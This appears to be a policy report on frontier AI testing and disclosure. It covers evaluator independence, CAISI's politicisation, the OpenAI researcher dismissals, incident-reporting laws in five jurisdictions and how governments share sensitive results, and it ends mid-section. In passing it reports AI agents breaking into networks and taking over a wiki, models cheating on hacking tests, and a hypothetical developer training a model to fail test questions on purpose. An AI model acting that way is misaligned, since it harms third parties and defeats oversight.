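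Under the proposal, the AI Office would score evaluators on criteria for qualification and independence. Qualified evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology or hacking, and be able to test models for systemic risks, which are roughly risks of large-scale harm. Independent evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants responded positively overall, but they raised concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

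The scores could matter a great deal because the AI Act and its code of practice both give external evaluators a role in assessing the most capable models, and a developer that can choose any evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Common criteria would also let other countries accept a European evaluator's findings without investigating the evaluator first.

Much would depend on how the AI Office combined the two scores. If it added them, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for qualification and 3 for independence would tie with one that got 6 for both, even though the first might work almost entirely for the company it is judging. A minimum for each score would prevent a high qualification score from making up for a lack of independence.

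Giving an evaluator more access can also make it less independent. An evaluator that works at a company's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools learns far more than one that sends prompts from outside, but the company has more influence over its daily work. Criteria that ruled out every such arrangement would be too strict. It would be better to judge each arrangement by who can end it, who decides what the evaluator may publish, and whether the evaluator could survive losing the company's cooperation.

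### CAISSI and the White House

State testers have a different weakness in that they depend on politicians for money and leadership. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, even though most leading developers are American. Developing a single frontier model costs many times CAISI's annual budget.

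CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has been acting director. CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in CAISSI's work and that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

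Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that CAISSI might soften or withhold its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards.

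Supporters reply that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. Because CAISSI helps to test frontier models under the administration's framework, being closer could also help its warnings reach the people who can act on them before a model is released. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department, to which CAISSI belongs, had shown the need to bring its leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

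Both sides have a point, but about different stages of the work. Closeness to the White House helps when officials have to act on a finding, but does harm if they can influence it. CAISSI could keep most of the benefit by having its scientists complete and sign their results before any political official sees them, and by keeping a record of later changes. Without a rule like this, foreign governments would have reason to wonder whether a mild verdict on an American model, or a harsh one on a Chinese model, was the testers' own.

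### The dismissals at OpenAI

External evaluators also rely on people inside the company who are willing to talk to them, so a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 matters beyond that company. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), another Associated Press report, gives both sides.

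OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not publicly specify what information was involved.

The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside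 and outside the company, had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

It is unclear from these accounts who was right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and employees can break a confidentiality rule for good or bad reasons. But colleagues who don't know what the rules allowed may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. An evaluator with excellent formal access could then miss a problem that several employees knew about.

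Access agreements could reduce that risk by listing what staff may tell an evaluator and whom they should ask when they are unsure. They could also require the company to tell the evaluator, and any government relying on the evaluator's work, when it disciplines someone over talking with the evaluator.

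## What must developers disclose today, and to whom?

Even an evaluator working on site at a company sees only what the company agrees to show, but laws can require more disclosure. By December 2026 the EU, California, South Korea and China all require developers to give a government some information about their models, and New York will join them on 1 January 2027. The laws differ in which companies they cover, what information they require and which offices receive it.

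| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | China's filing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 | August 2023 |
| **Who must comply** | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies as in California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Generative AI services for the public that could sway opinion |
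| **What they test or report** | Risk assessments, test results, safeguards, serious incidents | Their own safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, critical safety incidents | Their own safety framework, safety incidents | How they assessed and reduced risks | A security self-assessment with test questions |
| **Recipient** | AI Office | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Ministry of Science and ICT | Cyberspace Administration of China |
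| **Deadline** | By release; 2 to 15 days for incidents | By release; 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours for incidents | Set by the ministry | Before public launch |
| **What becomes public** | Summaries, where necessary | The framework and a release report, with redactions | The framework, with redactions | No test results | A list of registered services |
| **Penalty** | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Suspension of the service, or fines under other laws |

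The thresholds in the second row are based on the number of calculations a developer used to train a model. Suppose a company trains an unusually efficient model with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is five times the EU's threshold but only half of California's or South Korea's. The EU's AI Office would receive a full report, while California and South Korea might receive nothing, even if the model were very good at hacking.

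A low threshold has drawbacks too. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's rules for the most advanced models assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold, consider models' abilities as well as computing power, and let companies contest the presumption quickly.

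### The EU's model reports

The EU asks for the most detail. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a company following it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed.

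The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendments postponed many of the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit checks, to December 2027 or later. According to National Law Review, the duties for general-purpose models, including reporting, stayed on their original timetable.

Under the Code, a company gives the AI Office a model report by the day it releases the model. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It includes all test results that bear on systemic risk, how the testers elicited the model's abilities and scored the answers, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these exist. The company also describes how it expects to develop the model over the next six months, and how much access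 and how many resources its internal and external testers had. The report should make clear what token budget was used to obtain each score.

Companies must also include at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test, but five can easily miss cheating. If a model cheated in 10% of its attempts, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five would show it (1 − 0.9⁵). If it cheated in 1%, the chance is only 5%. The AI Office can ask for more, and 100 samples would raise the chance of catching the rarer cheating to 63%. Routinely asking for that many in hacking tests would be sensible, since UK AISI found attempts to cheat by every model it checked.

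The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The company publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days after release, as long as it provides an interim version first. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a replacement is about to come out. They must do so sooner if something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking a model safe enough.

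Until August 2026 the AI Office depended on developers' cooperation and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It can now demand information and access to models, backed by fines that WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, describes. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it information that a company has left out of its report.

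The summer's hacking incidents soon tested these powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report by Euronews that the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it does not, the EU's detailed reports would omit cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, which was carried out mainly by a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

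### California and New York

California requires less disclosure, but more of it is public. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks and decides on safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

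SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from that use, by default every three months. The summaries address a risk that pre-release tests miss, but it is much easier to be selective in a summary than in a full set of results.

The law holds companies to their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but doesn't prescribe any particular test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The rule may also encourage vague promises, since a company that writes "we may consider stopping training if the model passes this test" instead of "we will stop" can hardly break its word.

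Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. The main differences are that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days, and will have a dedicated office that publishes annual reports. A company that already complies with SB 53 will therefore have little new to publish.

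### What counts as an incident?

The EU's Code gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. In the first report, companies must name the victims or affected group and describe the chain of events. They must then provide updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the end of the incident.

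These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. If that was when OpenAI became aware, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. But an OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' activity in May, so a regulator might ask whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's. If it doesn't, a company whose teams are slow to tell management about an incident gets more time to report it.

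California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into a company's network and stole its data, the incident might not fall into any of these categories.

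Companies sometimes report more than they have to. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the episode hardly fits the AI Act's definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission didn't say when it received the report or which article the report came under. Signatories of the Code agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for companies to report doubtful cases.

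The Code doesn't require companies to report each near miss separately, but a near miss can oblige a company to update its model report or reassess its safety framework. In aviation, near-miss reports help regulators find faults before they kill anyone. A similar duty for AI agents would be useful, but it would need to define a near miss clearly, because an agent may try to access a system it is blocked from and give up thousands of times a day.

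### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies need a representative in South Korea to do this. The law itself sets no fixed deadline for reporting an incident, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Even after that, a fine of 30 million won is too small to matter much to a frontier developer, so the ministry will depend mostly on companies' willingness to cooperate.

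China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing from services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company files with the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China and waits for registration before opening a chatbot to the public. The filing includes the company's self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, the keywords it blocks and the questions it used for testing.

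Under a national standard in force since November 2025, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of which concern political content, discrimination or infringement of people's rights. In a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

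These requirements are much more specific than any in the American laws, but a high score would give a foreign government little evidence about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The measures also don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The 2026 changes to China's Cybersecurity Law added a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks, but did not make the filing a test of dangerous abilities.

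### Voluntary reports

Developers also disclose information voluntarily. The most international channel for this is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run the framework since February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they assess risks, protect their models, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

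Because companies all answer the same questionnaire, readers in any country can compare their answers. But companies write the answers themselves, and the questions cover how an organisation works in general, not what a particular model did in a test. Adding links to model reports and incident notices would make the questionnaire more useful without requiring a new treaty.

The United States has no federal disclosure law for frontier models. It relies on a voluntary framework under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to be "covered frontier models". A participating developer then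 gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this process as a licensing requirement.

The order's 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often describe it, so the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, roughly the minimum appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code, but the period can be much shorter because the order says "up to" 30 days.

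The White House has published the order but not the framework it called for. In early August it said that the framework was ready, and an official said that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using the tests (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

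The good reasons for keeping test questions secret don't justify hiding the procedure, because small developers can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published.

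The order also has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. It also recommends publishing criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both changes would make the results more credible within the United States, but foreign governments would still have to take them on trust.

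A developer can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major companies decline, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but they didn't include every frontier company or provide for any public account of the tests.

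### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California now requires large developers to publish them, and the EU's Code requires signatories to send theirs to the AI Office. How much a government learns from them depends largely on what each company chose to write.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most companies scored near zero on plans to look for risks not yet identified.

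The frameworks also left it unclear who had the final say, and they often qualified important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate." Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several measured risk relative to competitors' models, so if one company released a dangerous model, the others could use that to justify doing the same. Some companies had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

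Stelling and colleagues then calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is much higher than any real score because companies are strong on different criteria. For example, if one company scores 75% on audits and zero on thresholds, and another does the reverse, each averages 37.5%, but a company that matched the better score on each would average 75%. Most developers could therefore promise much more by adopting practices that other companies already use.

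The grades reflect what companies wrote, not how safe they are, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Their criteria also build on a risk management model that SaferAI itself helped develop and that a company might reasonably dispute. But even if every score were ten points too low, the frameworks would still differ too much for a government to rely on them as a common form of disclosure.

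The EU's Code requires a signatory to define measurable levels for each main risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. This rules out a framework whose only threshold is "severe". Companies can still choose different levels, so one may report an ability to the AI Office as acceptable while another reports the same ability as unacceptable.

### One model, four authorities

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has signed the EU's Code and launches Heron on the same day in the EU, the United States and China. Leading American developers don't normally offer their chatbots in mainland China, but this one does. A month later, a customer gives a Heron agent a routine office job. Without being told to, the agent breaks into another company's network and steals personal data.

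| Authority | On release day | After the theft, if nobody is hurt | If the attack also causes a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels: AI Office | Notification of the model, safety framework, full model report | A report within five days | The same five-day report, now including the death |
| Sacramento: Office of Emergency Services | The public framework and release report, plus confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Probably nothing | A report within 15 days, or a warning within 24 hours if more lives are in danger |
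| Washington: agencies under the executive order | Whatever the company volunteered, possibly including 30 days with the model | Nothing compulsory under the order | Nothing compulsory under the order |
| Beijing: Cyberspace Administration | Self-assessment, test questions and filing documents | A report within hours if the attack seriously affects the company's network in China | The same |

The European Commission has the fullest account of Heron on release day. It learned of the model well before then, because the company had to notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass the threshold. The company also had to finish its safety framework at least two weeks before the launch. But the Commission's AI Office may never have used the model unless it asked for access.

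How much the US government knows about Heron's hacking ability depends on whether the company took part in the framework. If it did, American testers may have spent weeks with the model and recorded a classified score. If it declined, they would have only the public documents. Even a high score might not reach EU regulators, because the EU's Code lets companies redact what national security laws require them to. The US government could therefore have the strongest evidence of a danger and prevent the company from reporting it to the EU.

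California's law requires developers to disclose much less than the EU's does, but most of what the state receives is public, so a Kenyan minister can read it on the same day as a Californian official. California's law may therefore be more useful than the EU's to countries without a frontier developer or a disclosure law of their own.

Chinese regulators have the most detailed record of which questions Heron refuses to answer, and probably the least evidence about hacking. China's separate rules on cybersecurity incidents give most operators four hours to report, but they apply only to networks in China. If the stolen data belonged to a company elsewhere, the Cyberspace Administration might first learn of the attack from news reports.

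Reporting duties also depend on what happens to the victim. If nobody dies, the company must report the same theft to Brussels within five days but may not have to report it to the other three capitals. From January, New York would also receive reports within 72 hours, but only of incidents that its law covers. A company could therefore comply with all of these rules without telling most of the governments concerned what its agent did.

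### Reports that stop at the border

Suppose the company that Heron attacked is in Kenya. The AI Office will know within five days who the victim was and how the attack happened, but none of the rules compared here requires it to tell the Kenyan government. The rules also don't require American officials to share a classified score that might have predicted the attack, or the Cyberspace Administration to share a security assessment. Kenya is a member of the Network, but membership gives it no right to these documents.

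Some of the laws allow the government that receives information to share it with others. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the federal government, and the AI Act permits some exchanges with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. The government that holds the information decides whether to share it. This also applies to full model reports, near misses and summaries of the risks from internal models, which together contain most of what other governments would need to judge a danger for themselves.

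Many governments have little risk information to exchange yet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, examined how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border exchange of risk information was one of the clearest gaps. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it could have missed confidential arrangements, but those wouldn't help governments outside them.

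In 2025, the experts who drafted the EU's Code expected the AI Office to receive information about companies' risk management that nobody else had, and urged it to work closely with other jurisdictions while protecting trade secrets and security. The Code already gives the Office a modest starting point for this, since each incident report must include any action the company recommends that the authorities take in response. The company could recommend warning the victim's government, and if it didn't, the AI Office could ask why.

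## Which results can governments safely share with one another?

Some of the test reports that governments don't share with one another would be dangerous to share in full. If a model completes a dangerous task during testing, the record may contain working attack code or a correct answer about a virus, and each additional reader could leak it. A government can usually decide what to do without those details, as long as it knows how dangerous the model is, how sure the testers are, and how it can protect its own people.

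### What makes a result sensitive

There are six main kinds of sensitive material, and they differ most in how long the secrecy has to last.

| Material | What could go wrong | When it stops being sensitive | What other governments can usually have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for harm | Someone follows them | Perhaps never | The score and the general type of task |
| Unpatched software flaws | Attackers exploit them before a fix exists | When most users have installed the fix | The affected product and advice on protecting it |
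| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Competitors copy them | When rivals catch up | The conclusion and a description of the evidence |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | A thief runs the model without safeguards | When equally able models are freely available | Supervised use of the model |
| Classified test material | Rivals learn what an intelligence agency knows or fears | When the government declassifies it | A score on a similar unclassified test |
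| Test questions | Developers train their models on them | When testers replace them | A sample of retired questions |

Governments need to take particular care when sharing software flaws because a partner government's intelligence service might want to exploit them. If a model finds a new flaw during a test, the testers should tell the software's maker first. They can tell other governments once a fix is ready, or sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

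Scores are usually safe to share, but an attacker could use a list of the topics on which a model beats specialists to decide what to ask it. "Trade secret" is the easiest label to abuse, since almost any fact about a model has some value to a competitor. A result that would only embarrass a company or a minister doesn't belong in the table.

### One biology result at three levels

Suppose the American government's testers examine Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, for its knowledge of virology. They could write up the result in three versions. The public one might read:

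> With its safeguards off, Heron correctly answered 61% of 200 questions about solving laboratory problems, with one attempt at each. The margin of error is 7 points. Specialists without AI averaged 42%. Before the test, we decided that a score of 50% would call for stronger safeguards, and the developer has now added them. We have withheld the questions, the answers and the scores by topic. Our conclusion does not depend on any other evidence.

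Partner governments would receive the same text with an addition:

> We first trained Heron to stop refusing. It scored 70% on the 80 questions about planning and 55% on the 120 about finding faults. A second team, using its own software, came within 4 points of our overall score. Our testers needed nine hours to get past the new safeguards. The developer plans to release Heron in three weeks. We advise you to check that companies selling synthetic DNA in your country screen their orders.

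The home government would also have the 200 questions, Heron's answers, the method that defeated the safeguards, and the developer's unpublished tests. Its scientists could use these to repeat the work and look for mistakes. A partner government couldn't repeat the work, but it could act before the release, which is probably more urgent. A rival government might get only the public version, plus a direct warning if its own people were in danger.

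All three versions should reach the same conclusion with the same confidence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how they can differ. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its own review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A foreign official who had read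 only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that the models might have crossed it.

### Sharing a conclusion without its contents

The simplest method is a secure room where experts from a partner government read the full evidence on a computer with no internet connection. They take away only notes that the host has checked. This suits long documents such as transcripts or training records, which nobody can memorise. It works less well for a short, dangerous trick that a visitor could remember. The host also decides what goes into the room, so visitors can't be sure they have seen everything.

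Testers can also test the model on the developer's servers, so that the weights stay there. But the developer may be able to record their questions, and the testers have to trust that the model they test is the one the company will release.

Even a small leak can spoil a private test set. Suppose a model can correctly answer 40% of a 200-question test, but its developer has obtained 40 of the questions. If the developer trains the model on the right answers to those 40, its score will rise to 52%. A developer that wants its model to look harmless could instead train it to fail them, which would lower the score to 32%. Testers can detect either trick by comparing the model's scores on old and new questions. But good questions take experts a long time to write, and careless use can leak the new ones too.

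Cryptography lets governments calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. Suppose three governments have recorded 4, 7 and 2 serious incidents and want to know only the total. Each splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The first government might split its 4 into 10, −9 and 3, the second its 7 into −2, 5 and 4, and the third its 2 into 6, −8 and 4. Each then adds up the numbers it holds and announces the sum. The sums are 14, −12 and 11, which add up to the correct total of 13. No government has learned another's count, although any two could work out the third's by sharing their own counts and subtracting them from the total. The method also can't stop a government from entering a false number.

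Running a whole frontier model on encrypted data is much harder. Methods that keep the data encrypted throughout can slow a calculation by a factor of thousands or more. At a thousand times slower, a one-day test would take almost three years.

Hardware-protected computation is far faster. The developer sends an encrypted model and the tester sends encrypted questions to a chip with a sealed area, which decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the score. The chip also signs a statement of which program it ran. Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, which may be hard for China if the maker is American. Researchers have also extracted secrets from such chips when they had physical access to the machine. And testers need to read transcripts to rule out cheating, which they can't do if only a score comes out. A sealed chip is therefore better for repeating an established test than for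 investigating a new danger.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It used an older method, in which evaluators work inside the company and report what the company allows. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

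METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Some of the evidence for this is public. Using Anthropic's version of a public index of benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public figures alone are therefore consistent with a much smaller speed-up than METR's headline estimate.

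METR had more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is good practice because readers can at least see the gaps. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have read the same data and disagreed.

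On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the redactions and request the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the material but that it didn't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

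Byrne has the better argument, because Anthropic withholds the evidence to avoid helping competitors, and a committee of Members of Parliament is not a competitor. Still, politicians may struggle to judge raw data on algorithmic progress, and a committee's papers can leak. UK AISI would be a more suitable first reader. It already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, and it could tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from the hidden evidence without revealing it.

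Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions if there would have been no report without them, but thinks the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version. However, companies that expect a subpoena may let evaluators see less. A law requiring companies to give evaluators access would reduce this risk.

### The encryption findings

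Anthropic has published some dangerous-sounding research in full. Its July 2026 paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production, so publication helped other researchers without putting users at risk.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography,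 which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, were unaffected.

By then a partial version had been circulating for three days. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of American national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, and mentioned recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that US, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined in urging a faster move. The three countries already belong to the same intelligence-sharing alliance. How much the Americans told the other two is not public, but British officials confirmed that the discovery existed.

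So governments can agree on what people should do while keeping the reason secret. They agreed less on how to describe the threat. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions, which ranged from the NSA's call for immediate action to British officials' assurance that there was "no immediate threat". Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was a big deal, but that he couldn't yet give all the details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

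The warnings were easier to reconcile than they sounded, because replacing encryption takes years and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Replacing it can therefore be urgent even if nobody can break it today. Governments that plan to release part of a finding should first agree on a common text covering who is affected, what they should do and by when, and how soon harm could occur.

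Partial disclosure can also reveal more than intended. The companies' statement didn't name the weak systems, but Tsai quotes Prince as telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common methods, was affected. That advice is useful to defenders, but attackers can also use it to decide where to look.

Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a secret attack works without learning how. Suppose a company says it can forge a certain kind of digital signature. A sceptical government creates a new private key and its matching public key, then sends the company the public key and a message to sign. If the company returns a valid signature, it has demonstrated the attack without revealing its method, because only the holder of the private key should be able to produce one. But this test works only for attacks that are practical to carry out. If a discovery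 makes an attack need a thousand times less computation but still too much to run, the company could demonstrate it only on a deliberately weakened version of the system. It could also provide a computer-checked proof, but the proof would probably reveal the method, and experts would still have to confirm that it proved the right claim.

An international testing system should use post-quantum cryptography from the start. If one government sends another a confidential test report with older encryption, an adversary could record it and decrypt it years later, when any harmful instructions in it might still work. Sealed chips often use elliptic-curve signatures to prove which program they ran, and those signatures may need to be replaced too.

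### CAISSI stops publishing

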